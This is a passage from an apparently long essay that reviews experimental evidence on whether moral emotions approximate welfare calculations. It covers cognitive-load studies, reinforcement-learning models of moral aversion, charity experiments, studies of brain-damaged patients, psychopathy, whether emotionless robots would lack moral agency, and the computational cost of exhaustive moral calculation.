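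Researchers can test whether a feeling causes a moral judgment by changing the feeling and seeing whether the judgment changes too. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, pooled 50 studies in which experimenters made people feel disgust unrelated to the act they were judging, for example with a bad smell. The disgusted participants judged slightly more harshly, by 0.11 standard deviations. This effect disappeared when Landy and Goodwin corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

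This counts against the idea that people judge an act by whatever they happen to be feeling. It is weaker evidence against disgust at the act itself affecting their judgment, because people may realise that a smell in the room is irrelevant. A better test would change how people feel about an act without changing what they believe about it, which is difficult because the feeling depends largely on the beliefs.

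### Judging while distracted

According to Greene's dual-process theory, automatic emotional responses drive typically "deontological" judgments, which appeal to duties and rights, such as refusing to kill one person to save several. Slower, controlled reasoning drives typically utilitarian judgments. If the theory is right, distracting people should interfere with their utilitarian judgments but not their deontological ones.

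Greene, Morelli and colleagues (2008), in *Cognitive load selectively interferes with utilitarian moral judgment*, tested this prediction on 82 students, using personal dilemmas that reliably divide opinion. According to Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, the participants also had to watch a stream of numerals and respond whenever a 5 appeared. The distraction slowed utilitarian judgments but not deontological ones, which suggests that utilitarian judgments take effort. It did not make utilitarian judgments less common, so the experiment does not show that people reach different verdicts when they cannot make that effort.

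In Greene's 2009 reply, however, participants who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than their other answers when nothing distracted them. Perhaps some people have practiced utilitarian thinking enough for it to become quick.

Larger studies have mostly found that time pressure and distraction have little effect on the verdicts themselves. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 543 people answered under time pressure and 559 had to wait before answering. The hurried group gave utilitarian answers in 48.6% of dilemmas and the delayed group in 45.3%. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what the theory predicts. In a separate experiment with 311 people, distraction had no significant effect either.

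Rehren (2024), in *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. Some studies had encouraged people to reflect, and others had made reflection harder by distracting, tiring or hurrying them. The more reflective groups were more utilitarian by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). A difference of that size would mean that the average person in the more reflective group was more utilitarian than about 52% of the other group. Rehren found signs of publication bias, and one correction for it reduced the estimate to −0.02. A small effect may still exist, because the estimate was slightly larger (0.11) and statistically significant in studies that had checked that their method affected people's thinking.

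These results weaken the evidence that feeling produces one kind of answer and calculation the other. They do not show that feeling has no influence, because people who reflect may find good reasons for either answer. Quinlan and Cohen object to inferring a mental process from a verdict at all, because the inference works only if calculation always favours sacrificing the one person and nobody makes mistakes. In the example of Jim and the captain, calculation favoured refusing to kill once Jim doubted the captain's promise. A participant who doubts that a man's body can stop a trolley might refuse to push him for a similar reason, but a researcher would record the answer as deontological.

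People may also give some weight to consequences when they respond quickly. *Dual processes and moral conflict* reports evidence that people who give deontological answers are intuitively sensitive to utilitarian considerations. This makes Greene's division less sharp, but it supports the proxy claim, which requires feelings to contain some information about outcomes.

### Automatic settings and unfamiliar problems

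Greene compares the moral mind to a camera with automatic settings, such as "portrait" and "landscape", and a manual mode. In this comparison, emotional responses are the automatic settings and conscious reasoning is the manual mode. *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (Greene, 2013) describes the automatic settings as efficient but inflexible and the manual mode as flexible but inefficient. In a piece on the website Edge, Greene adds that someone using manual mode has to know what they are doing and can make mistakes.

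Greene (2014), in *Beyond point-and-shoot morality*, uses this comparison to argue about which judgments to trust. An automatic response works well only if it contains the right information, and the only known sources of that information are genes, culture and personal experience. If none of these has given people enough experience of a problem, it would be "a cognitive miracle" for their instincts about it to be reliable. Greene concludes that people facing unfamiliar problems should rely less on emotion and more on conscious reasoning. He thinks this favours certain forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. He suspects that the footbridge case is unfamiliar in this sense, because violence against an innocent person is hardly ever the only way to do much more good.

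Like Szigeti's view, this supports replacing feelings only in some kinds of cases. In *Neurons and normativity*, Dale (2020) criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity, which is certainly hard to apply. Hardly anyone has had to stop a trolley with a stranger's body, but everyone has seen people push each other. A chess master may have good intuitions about a new position because parts of it resemble positions she has seen before. Whether the footbridge case is familiar depends on which of its features matter morally. If the feature that matters is violence against an innocent person, people have plenty of relevant experience.

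Conscious reasoning also needs information. Someone working out the effects of a new technology has to estimate probabilities, and those estimates are unreliable too without experience. Greene's argument gives a reason to distrust instincts about new problems, but to prefer a calculation we also need a reason to think its inputs are better.

Dale and Gawronski, in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims*, examine another of Greene's arguments. People condemn a harm more when the agent uses "personal force", meaning their own muscles, to push the victim. Greene considers this morally irrelevant and concludes that the judgments it influences are somewhat unreliable. But personal force explains only part of the difference between the trolley cases. According to research by Greene and others that Cushman (2013) reviews, about half of the difference comes from whether the victim is harmed as a means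 or as a side effect. The man on the footbridge is a means of stopping the trolley, while the person on the side track is just in its way. Many philosophers think this distinction matters morally, so the argument about personal force cannot discredit the whole reaction to the footbridge case.

The philosopher Peter Railton thinks Greene's picture of moral intuition is too unflattering, partly because intuition need not be fast and automatic. In his reply, Greene (2017) agrees that progress depends on understanding the mechanisms behind intuitions better. Cushman has proposed one such mechanism in detail.

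### Learning the value of an action

Cushman thinks that "emotion" and "reasoning" are poor names for the two processes. An emotional response has to process information to distinguish pushing someone from flipping a switch. Reasoning has to include values, because knowing that five is more than one moves nobody to act unless they also value saving more lives. He suggests that the difference is between valuing actions and valuing outcomes, and he explains it with two kinds of learning from computer science.

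Suppose a learner has to get through a maze of numbered squares by moving north, south, east or west. Each step carries a small penalty, and reaching the goal brings a large reward. A model-based learner builds a map, works out the total reward for different routes, and takes the best one. If the map changes, the learner can recalculate immediately, but the number of possible routes grows quickly with the size of the maze. Explicitly calculating expected utility is model-based evaluation.

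A model-free learner has no map. It stores one number for each possible move from each square, and it tends to choose the move with the highest number. It learns these numbers by correcting its own errors:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

The fraction α sets how fast the learner adjusts. In Cushman's example, a learner that expects 1.3 and receives 2.0 raises the stored value to 1.5, so α is about 0.29. Over time, the stored value approaches an average of past rewards, with more weight on recent ones.

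The learner also has to credit early moves that lead to a reward much later. Suppose moving east from square 24 reaches the goal, so that move gains a positive value. Later, the learner happens to move east from square 23 to square 24. There is no reward in square 24, but the learner treats the value of the move available there as if it were a reward, so moving east from square 23 gains value too. Values spread backwards in this way until the learner can follow them from the start of the maze, although it has no record of where any move leads.

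Rats sometimes behave as if they learned like this. In one procedure, a rat learns to press a lever for food, leaves the box, eats until it wants no more, and then returns. Under some conditions it presses the lever again, although it no longer wants the food. The stored value of pressing has not changed. Under other conditions it presses less, so rats seem to use both kinds of learning.

Cushman applies this to the trolley cases. Most pushes that people have made or seen ended badly, with a distressed victim or a punishment, so pushing has a negative stored value. Flipping a switch has no such history. The distinction between means and side effects has a similar explanation, because people can store values for choosing a goal as well as for moving their bodies. Pushing the man involves adopting the goal of harming him, while diverting the trolley does not, even though someone dies. The model-free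 system also stores values mainly for doing things, and much less for not doing them, which could explain why people usually think it worse to poison someone than to withhold an antidote.

People have strong reactions to acts they have never performed, such as shooting somebody. Cushman argues that this is possible because they can learn stored values from watching others, from films and from what they are told.

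In his division, model-based thinking is utilitarian only if the values it uses are utilitarian. He points out that someone who works out consequences could care only about her own reputation, or could give more weight to nearby lives than to distant ones.

The theory suggests a precise version of the proxy claim. Suppose Mara has learned a stored value for breaking a confidence from the many times she and people around her have done so, and the rewards she learned from equal the welfare totals used earlier. Telling scored −2 in the riskier cases and +4 in the safer ones, and eight cases in ten were riskier. The average is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 4 = −0.8. Because this is negative, the thought of telling always feels bad, and she always stays silent. Her feeling is then accurate about confidences in general but wrong about each of the safer cases. When Tom's move abroad makes discovery unlikely,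 her guilt does not change, for the same reason that the well-fed rat keeps pressing the lever.

In reality, as with Borotschnig's emotional labels, the stored value would reflect only the effects that Mara experienced or heard about.

### Recoiling from pretend violence

If actions have stored values, people should dislike performing a violent action even when they know it will hurt nobody. Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder*, tested this on 108 people. One group performed five acts of pretend violence against a research assistant and a doll. The acts included smashing the assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under a false trouser leg), firing a metal replica gun in his face, and hitting a lifelike baby doll against a table. Another group watched someone else do these things. A third group made similar movements without the violence, such as cutting a cardboard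 loaf with a rubber knife. The experimenter emphasised that everything was pretend.

The researchers measured how much participants' blood vessels narrowed, a typical response to unpleasant stress. While people waited to begin, resistance to blood flow rose by an average of 75 units in those about to perform the violence, 34 in those about to watch it, and 29 in the third group. The result suggests that some of the aversion is to the action itself, because watching should have been as stressful as performing if the stress came only from imagining an injury.

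Those who performed the violence differed from those who watched it in how their blood vessels reacted, but the two groups reported equally negative feelings. The physiological analysis left out 33 participants, mostly because of faulty equipment, mistakes or implausible readings. Across all three groups, people with stronger physiological reactions were less willing to harm one person to save several (a correlation of −0.32). But those who performed the violence did not answer the dilemmas differently from the other groups. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the aversion exists than that it causes moral judgments.

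The bodily reaction occurred when the expected harm was almost zero, which is the important point for the proxy claim. Cushman and colleagues also describe the opposite failure. Signing an order for torture or pressing a button that releases a bomb may provoke little aversion, because neither involves a movement that people associate with a victim's distress. If so, the feeling is a poor guide in some cases where a great deal of welfare is at stake.

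### One victim or many

Charity experiments test more directly than trolley cases whether the strength of a feeling varies with the number of people affected. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, let people donate some of the five dollars they had earned for filling in a questionnaire. Those who read about Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about millions of hungry people in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43.

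In a further experiment, participants first answered questions that put them in either a calculating or an emotional frame of mind. Those in the calculating frame of mind gave less to Rokia but no more to the statistical victims. This gives some reason to doubt that calculation will correct the bias. Doing arithmetic seems to have weakened people's sympathy without leading them to give weight to the larger number of victims, as a utilitarian calculation would.

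The comparison between Rokia and the statistics changes several things at once, including how vivid the appeal is. *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll and colleagues, 2014) describes a cleaner comparison by Kogut and Ritov, who asked for donations towards life-saving treatment for either one sick child or a group of eight, with the same total cost in both appeals. If each dollar brings the treatment equally closer, a dollar given to the group does eight times as much expected good, so sympathy proportional to expected welfare would be eight times as strong for the group. Instead, people tended to report more distress and compassion for a single identified child than for a group, even when everyone in the group was identified too.

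Västfjäll and colleagues measured compassion for children in need through self-reports and bodily responses, and found that it may begin to fade with the second child. Describing several children as a unit reversed the decline. If compassion depended only on the children's welfare, this change in wording should have made no difference.

Later research has often failed to find the effect on donations. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated Small, Loewenstein and Slovic's comparison with about 1,000 Americans online and found no difference in donations. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also found no difference in effectiveness between appeals about one victim and about many.

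In the experiments reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying a victim made people feel more emotion every time the researchers measured it, but never made them willing to donate more and once made them willing to donate less. The same experiments tried "unit asking", in which donors first say how much they would give to help one child and then how much they would give to help the whole group. This generally affected how much people were willing to donate, but not their emotions. So a donor could use sympathy to judge how much one child matters and then take the number of children into account separately. The proxy claim would then be false of her sympathy for the group, but her sympathy for one child would still supply a value that the calculation needs.

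Sympathy sometimes varies as a utilitarian would want. In *Stimulating Influenza Vaccination via Prosocial Motives*, 2,968 people read about a young flu victim, an old one, or flu in general. Average sympathy was 6.05 for the young victim, 5.56 for the old one and 5.32 for the general information. A younger person usually has more years to lose, so the difference between the two victims may reflect a difference in welfare. Welfare probably doesn't explain the lower figure for the general information, since flu affects far more than one person.

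The donor's mood also affects giving. Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, found that people in a negative mood gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones, while people in a positive mood showed no such preference. Emotional reactions to the victims followed the same pattern. The victims' needs were the same whatever the donor's mood, so at least part of the response depended on something other than the victims' welfare.

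### Sacrificing one person and caring about everyone

The trolley and charity experiments test different parts of utilitarianism. In trolley research, a "utilitarian" answer usually means accepting harm to one person to save several. But act utilitarianism also requires people to give a stranger's welfare as much weight as their own. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2018) introduced a questionnaire that measures the two attitudes separately. "Instrumental harm" is willingness to sacrifice someone for a greater good, and "impartial beneficence" is equal concern for everyone's welfare.

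In the general population, people who scored high on impartial beneficence (concern for everyone's welfare equally) did not reliably score high on instrumental harm (willingness to harm some people to help more). Impartial beneficence went with greater empathic concern, while instrumental harm went with less empathic concern and more psychopathic traits. So someone who gives the utilitarian answer to the footbridge dilemma, which is to push a man to his death to save several others, may have calculated carefully or may simply not mind hurting him.

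Sympathy seems to bring people closer to the utilitarian answer when they are asked how much to give to strangers, but further from it when they are asked whether to kill one person to save five. This makes its overall effect harder to state, because an average across both kinds of question would depend on how many of each the researcher included. Also, a person or machine that is more willing to sacrifice people does not necessarily care equally about everyone.

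### Which quantity a feeling approximates

In ordinary life, an act that lowers total welfare usually also hurts someone visibly, violates someone's rights and risks punishment. A feeling triggered by any one of these features would therefore occur in mostly the same cases as a feeling triggered by another. Experimenters can invent unusual cases that separate the features, which rules out some explanations of what people's feelings respond to. The reaction to the pretend gun shows that the aversion does not depend only on expected harm. The charity studies make it unlikely that sympathy is proportional to the number of people who need help.

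Experiments cannot show whether a feeling is a bad approximation to welfare or a good response to something else. Suppose a donor feels equally sorry for one sick child and for a group of eight. Her sympathy may be a poor estimate of the total benefit of treatment, or it may be an accurate response to how badly each child needs help, which is the same in both cases. Both descriptions predict the same ratings and donations. Calling her sympathy mistaken assumes that it should follow the total, and that assumption comes from utilitarianism, not from the data. Greene and colleagues were careful about this in 2001, when they called their conclusion "descriptive rather than prescriptive".

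Unusual cases also provide little evidence of how reliable a feeling is in general. Suppose that in 95 of 100 everyday situations, the acts that people punish are exactly the ones that lower total welfare. A feeling that responded only to the risk of punishment would give the utilitarian answer in those 95, but an experimenter who tested it only on the other five would find it wrong every time. To estimate the regret from following a feeling, researchers would need a representative sample of real choices and the effects of each option on everyone concerned. Experimenters can stipulate the effects in a trolley case, but the case gives no information about how often people face a choice like it.

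## Studies of people with reduced emotion

Experimenters find it hard to change how someone feels about an act without also changing what they believe about it, but some brain injuries come close to doing this. Adults with damage to both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low behind the forehead and near the midline, often keep their intelligence and their knowledge of moral rules but lose much of their guilt, embarrassment and sympathy. If those feelings are only shortcuts, patients who can still reason should manage without them, and do better than healthy people wherever the shortcuts go wrong.

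### Feelings that narrow the options

The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain why such patients make poor decisions despite their intelligence. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) describes a somatic marker as a feeling that a person has learned to connect with a predicted outcome. The marker is a bodily ("somatic") reaction, or the brain's representation of one, that tags an option as good or bad. People need not be conscious of it.

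Markers would help by reducing the number of options to consider. Suppose Mara has ten possible moves at each of three stages, which makes 1,000 sequences to compare. If a bad feeling rules out six moves at every stage, only 64 sequences remain. The feeling can be a poor estimate of value and still help, as long as it rarely rules out the best option. The hypothesis therefore supports something weaker than the proxy claim, since it requires feelings only to make a calculation manageable, not to match its result.

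*Spock's Dirty Little Secret*, a post on an internet forum about rationality, gives a much stronger, popular version of this claim, concluding that "without emotions, we couldn't reason at all". One commenter objected that people with damage to the emotional centres of the brain get little done but can still tell truth from falsehood. Research on these patients fits the commenter's view better, because many of them reason normally but still choose badly.

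### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game to measure this problem. The player starts with $2,000 in play money and chooses cards from four decks, trying to win as much as possible. The game ends after 100 cards, but the player does not know this in advance. Every card wins the player some money, and some cards also carry a penalty. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the payoffs card by card.

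| Deck | Win on every card | Penalties in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

A card from A or B loses $25 on average, and a card from C or D gains $25. These averages are expected utilities with money in place of welfare, so the game has a correct answer, unlike trolley cases. But the bad decks look better at first. After eight cards from B, a player is $800 up, compared with $400 from D, and B's one huge penalty comes on the ninth card.

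Healthy players start with the bad decks and gradually move to the good ones, while patients with ventromedial damage keep returning to the bad ones. In a 1997 experiment, the Iowa group also measured skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Both patients and healthy players reacted after seeing a win or a loss. Healthy players also began to react in the five seconds before they took a card from a risky deck, and according to Bechara and colleagues they did so before they could say which decks were bad. The patients did not react in advance. Several of them eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

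This last result is the main evidence that reasoning and knowledge are not enough, but it is less clear that a missing feeling explains it. The patients leave a bad deck after a loss, as healthy people do, but they come back sooner and more often. An analysis by Stout and others, which Bechara and colleagues cite, found that the patients' choices followed the most recent outcome instead of all the outcomes so far. In the learning rule Cushman uses, their α would be close to 1, so each new result would almost replace the stored value. Deck B would then seem worth $100 after nine draws out of ten. On this reading, the patients have a stored value for each deck, but it depends on too little of their experience.

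### What healthy players know

*A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis* (Maia and McClelland, 2004) challenged the claim that the body reacts before the player knows. The Iowa group had interrupted the game to ask players open questions about what they knew and how they felt about the game. People often leave things out when they answer such questions. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its wins and losses, and name the deck they would pick if they had to stay with it. Another 20 students answered the original questions.

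From the first interruption, after 20 cards, most students who got the detailed questions knew which decks had given them the best results so far. Nearly everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. The students knew the better strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland concluded that explaining how healthy people play does not require unconscious markers. But they tested no patients and did not measure skin conductance, so their experiment could not show that the markers were absent.

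Bechara and colleagues replied that their hypothesis concerns whether an emotional signal is present, regardless of what the player consciously knows. They also asked why, if knowledge causes the skin reaction, the patients who knew which decks were bad had no reaction to them. This is a good question, and the students' answers do not help with it. Bechara and colleagues gave a weaker reply to another criticism. Maia and McClelland had suggested that the patients might just have trouble giving up a choice that used to pay. Bechara and colleagues answered that giving it up requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is a somatic marker. If every failure to stop counts as a missing marker, it is hard to see what result could refute the hypothesis.

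According to Chiu and colleagues, Maia and McClelland said in their rejoinder that they had not shown the hypothesis to be false, only that a simpler explanation was available for healthy players. Later evidence has mostly favoured them. In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) recorded both knowledge and skin conductance. Their participants played well, although their skin reactions before a choice did not differ between good and bad decks at any stage. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* describes that result and adds further tests, using a game whose odds changed during play, that also failed to support the hypothesis.

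Healthy players are not especially good at the game either. Chiu and colleagues reanalysed the students' choices and found that those who answered the original questions took an average of 27.0 cards from deck B and 14.4 from deck A, although the two decks lose the same amount. They took 28.0 from deck D, hardly more than from B, even though a card from D is worth $50 more on average. Chiu and colleagues think players respond to how often a deck wins or loses and neglect the size of the losses.

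These students took 58.6 cards from the good decks and 41.4 from the bad ones. At the decks' average payoffs, they would gain (58.6 − 41.4) × $25 = $430, against $2,500 for someone who knew the decks from the start. Some of that $2,070 shortfall is unavoidable, because players must sample the decks to learn which are good. But if feelings guide healthy players, those feelings seem to respond to how often a deck loses, which is a poor proxy for expected value when one rare loss outweighs nine wins.

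### Sacrificing one person to save several

Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave moral dilemmas to six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on both sides of the brain, 12 people with damage to areas not thought important for emotion, and 12 people with no brain damage. All six patients had weak skin reactions to emotional pictures. A psychologist who did not know the study's purpose used interviews and relatives' reports to rate the patients' guilt, empathy and embarrassment, and judged all three severely impaired in five of the six.

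The participants read 50 scenarios, and the groups did not differ on those that had no moral content or involved only indirect harm. Another 21 scenarios were "personal", such as the footbridge case. In eight of these, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, almost all the healthy participants and those with other brain damage refused to do the harm, and the six patients refused every time. In the other 13, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, the patients were more willing to do the harm than the other groups.

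Koenigs and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio. The odds of a "yes" are the share of yes answers divided by the share of no answers. The patients' odds were 4.70 times those of the healthy participants and 5.38 times those of people with other brain damage. For example, if healthy people said yes to an act 30% of the time, a ratio of 4.70 would mean that the patients said yes about 67% of the time. In all 13 scenarios, a larger share of the patients said yes than of either comparison group.

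The patients rejected all eight of the clear wrongs, so they were not answering at random or approving of everything. Other healthy people had rated those eight acts about as emotional as the 13 in dispute. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, both for promoting welfare and against harming people, but had less aversion to make them reject the harm when those rules conflicted. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that other researchers have found the same pattern of answers, and that patients show no skin reaction before they endorse a harm. These findings are better evidence than the brain scans that emotion influences moral judgments, because the scans could not separate causes from effects.

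The patients may have been willing to harm someone to save others because they minded the harm less, so their answers are not good evidence that they calculate. A person who was calculating should become more willing as the number of lives saved rises, but Koenigs and colleagues sorted the scenarios by how much people disagreed about them, not by the number of lives. They also asked "Would you…?", which someone can answer without deciding what would be right.

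Other judgments by such patients look less utilitarian. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, they tend to judge acts by how things turned out and neglect what the person intended. Suppose a woman stirs a powder that she thinks is probably poison into a colleague's coffee, but it turns out to be sugar. Someone who looks only at the outcome will be inclined to excuse her, but on the evidence she had, the act's expected utility was terrible. Expected utility takes into account what could have happened, and these patients seem to give that too little weight.

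### Refusing unfair offers

In the same year, the same laboratory got what looks like the opposite result with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. After a rejection, neither player gets anything. *A review of neuroeconomic gameplay in psychiatric disorders* reports that people tend to reject offers of less than about 30% of the money. In *Irrational economic decision-making after ventromedial prefrontal damage*, Koenigs and Tranel (2007) had seven patients respond to 22 different proposers, each splitting $10. The patients rejected offers of $3, $2 and $1 more often than the comparison groups did.

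Someone who rejects an offer of $2 loses $2 and costs the proposer $8. If a dollar is worth the same to both, every rejection in a single round destroys $10 worth of benefit, however unfair the split. A utilitarian calculator would therefore accept every offer, and so would a selfish one. In this game the patients were further from the utilitarian answer than healthy people were, so their answers to the dilemmas are not a sign of better calculation.

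Koenigs and colleagues explain the two results by suggesting that the damage weakens concern for other people, which matters in the dilemmas, but makes anger harder to control when somebody provokes the patient directly. *The role of social cognition in decision making* casts doubt on whether any simple account of altered emotion can explain both results, and notes that the game involved real gains and losses while the dilemmas had no consequences. The two explanations are compatible. If the first is right, the patients still have some moral emotions, since anger at unfair treatment is one of the emotions that the proxy claim is about.

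Losing some emotional influence helps in certain tasks. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 17 people with damage on one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with ventromedial damage on both sides. The participants learned which of two options was more likely to win, and then bet on it. Healthy people let their previous bet influence the next one, but the patients were less prone to such biases. The replacement claim would predict this result, but the task concerned the patients' own winnings, not morality.

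Patients' preferences also remain fairly orderly. In *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, Yu, Dana and Kable (2022) had people choose repeatedly between artworks, chocolate bars and gambles. The patients' choices varied more when the same question was repeated, but they were consistent with transitive preferences, so one could still assign utilities to what the patients wanted.

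Act utilitarianism also requires people to help strangers. *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering* reports that patients with damage to this region are less willing to help someone in distress. Patients who are also more willing to push a man off a bridge resemble the people in Kahane and Everett's research who scored high on instrumental harm but not on impartial beneficence.

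### What an injury removes

Six or seven patients is a very small sample. In a group of six, one unusual person can shift the average by as much as 17 percentage points, and two of the comparisons in the dilemma study only just reached statistical significance. The brain damage was also not specific to emotion. Four of the six patients had a burst aneurysm and two had an operation to remove a tumour, and neither kind of damage stops at the border of a brain region.

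Even damage confined to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex would show only that the region is necessary for normal judgment, and the region has several functions. Schneider and Koenigs (2017), in *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, say it has a critical role in aspects of cognition and behaviour as well as emotion. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, explain that many researchers believe it puts the value of different options on a common scale. They think it is unclear whether a single mechanism does this for both economic and social choices. Hu and Jiang (2014), in *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment*, also describe its exact function in moral judgment as underspecified. If its main function is comparing values, the patients have lost part of what moral calculation requires, and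 we should not expect them to show what calculation without emotion is like.

Damage to the hippocampus, a structure best known for its role in memory, can change verdicts in the other direction. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that people with this damage approved of sacrificing one person less often than healthy people did. Their skin conductance showed that they were also more emotionally aroused. This strengthens the link between emotion and refusing to harm, but it also shows that damage outside the ventromedial region can alter both.

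People without this particular injury can also show a utilitarian pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists similar results for people with other frontal head injuries and with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found the pattern in 20 people dependent on alcohol, compared with 20 who were not. Reduced concern for the victim is a much likelier explanation than improved moral calculation, which few people would expect dementia or heavy drinking to produce.

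### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, shallow emotion and a lack of guilt. It offers a different test because psychopaths typically show these traits from early in life rather than after an injury. Given Bartels and Pizarro's findings on psychopathic traits in the general population, one might expect diagnosed psychopaths to be especially willing to sacrifice one person to save several.

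The results for psychopathic offenders are mixed. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) found that they gave the same pattern of answers to moral dilemmas as other offenders and healthy people, and judged personal harms less permissible than impersonal ones. Koenigs, Kruepke and colleagues (2012) found that, among psychopathic prisoners, only those with low anxiety were more willing than other prisoners to commit personal harms for a greater good. Perhaps only some psychopaths lack the relevant feelings, or perhaps many have learned which answers other people expect.

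If the first study is right, people with very little guilt can still recognise which acts others consider wrong. That would weaken the idea that people detect wrongness through guilt. It fits better with the view Hare held when he defended trained feelings, that guilt mainly stops people from doing what they already know to be wrong. The gamblers who identified the bad decks but kept choosing them had a similar gap between what they knew and what they did.

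### Would a robot without emotions be a psychopath?

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argues that a robot that followed moral rules without emotions would be "psychopathic", and dangerous because it would lack full moral agency. People use emotions to tell morally different situations apart, so he would not want such robots in an army, for example. But future robots might learn to appear to have emotions, and he thinks this may be enough for them to be moral, because people also have only appearances to go on when they deal with each other.

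The evidence from patients supports only part of this argument. Patients with almost no guilt still rejected all the clear wrongs, so telling right from wrong in simple cases does not seem to require much feeling at the time. The patients mostly failed in harder cases and in acting on what they knew. A robot could avoid the second problem if its program scored the available acts and then performed the one with the highest score, because it would not need a separate feeling to make it act on its judgment.

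The comparison is also limited because patients and machines lack emotion for different reasons. A patient has lost a working part of a brain that relied on emotion to value things. A machine could be built to value them in another way, for instance with numbers that its designers specify or that it infers from people's answers, so lacking emotion need not impair it as it impairs the patient. Roboticists have also given some robots a signal modelled on guilt, so a machine without feelings might still have some of guilt's functions.

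But Coeckelbergh's worry still applies if the machine's values are wrong. Imagine someone who makes no arithmetic errors in Mara's sum but does not care whether Tom is hurt. He leaves out the last term, so telling scores 0.6 × 20 − 5 = +7 instead of −2, and he gives away the secret. A machine whose designers forgot the same term would make the same choice and, like a psychopath, would give no weight to hurting Tom.

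The age at which people suffer brain damage is relevant to whether designers could avoid such omissions by letting the machine learn. Koenigs and colleagues' patients were injured as adults, after decades in which they could learn from guilt and sympathy what hurts other people. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour, and that attempts to correct it repeatedly fail. The adults' sound judgment in simple cases may therefore depend on emotions they used to have. A machine that never had emotions would need some other way to learn that Tom's loss counts, and a built-in reason to change when it got this wrong.

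Making a robot appear to have emotions would not be enough. Novelli, in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Ethics*, thinks that behaviour can provide evidence of an AI's mental states, and uses psychopathy to illustrate the approach. But a display of remorse is only a small part of behaviour, and a robot could apologise convincingly to Tom and still leave him out of its calculations the next time.

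## Complexity analysis: how much computing the calculation needs

A machine designed to include Tom's feelings would still have to do the calculation, which can be enormous. If the machine has ten options at each of 30 steps, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. Checking them all to find the best one, at 10¹⁸ evaluations a second, would take 10¹² seconds, or about 32,000 years. A machine a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time, because each extra step multiplies the work by ten.

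A person who could evaluate one sequence a second would need nearly three hours to check every sequence of four steps. In that time the machine, which is a billion billion times faster, could check every sequence of 22 steps, a gain of only 18. If chance meant that each option could turn out in two ways, the number of possible histories over 30 steps would rise to 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹.

These figures assume that the machine checks every possibility, but sometimes a method with fewer evaluations is available. If the situation has only 1,000 possible states, and what happens next depends only on the current state, the machine can start at the last step, store the best option for each state, and work backwards. That takes 30 steps × 1,000 states × 10 options = 300,000 evaluations. This works well for Cushman's maze, which has many routes but few squares. Moral situations tend to have far more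 states. If each of 100 people can be well or badly off, there are 2¹⁰⁰ states, which is again about 10³⁰.

### Tractable and intractable problems

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with the size of the input, n. A problem is tractable if some method solves every case in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n². It is intractable if no method can do this, for example if every method needs 2ⁿ steps in some cases. When n is 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Faster hardware shortens each step but does not reduce the number required.

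Suppose a council has to decide which of 30 measures to take before a flood. If the effects of each measure don't depend on the others, it can consider each one once and adopt those that do more good than harm. But a shelter across the river may be useless unless the buses run, and two good measures may need the same road. If the measures can interact in arbitrary ways, the council has to compare every one of just over a billion combinations.

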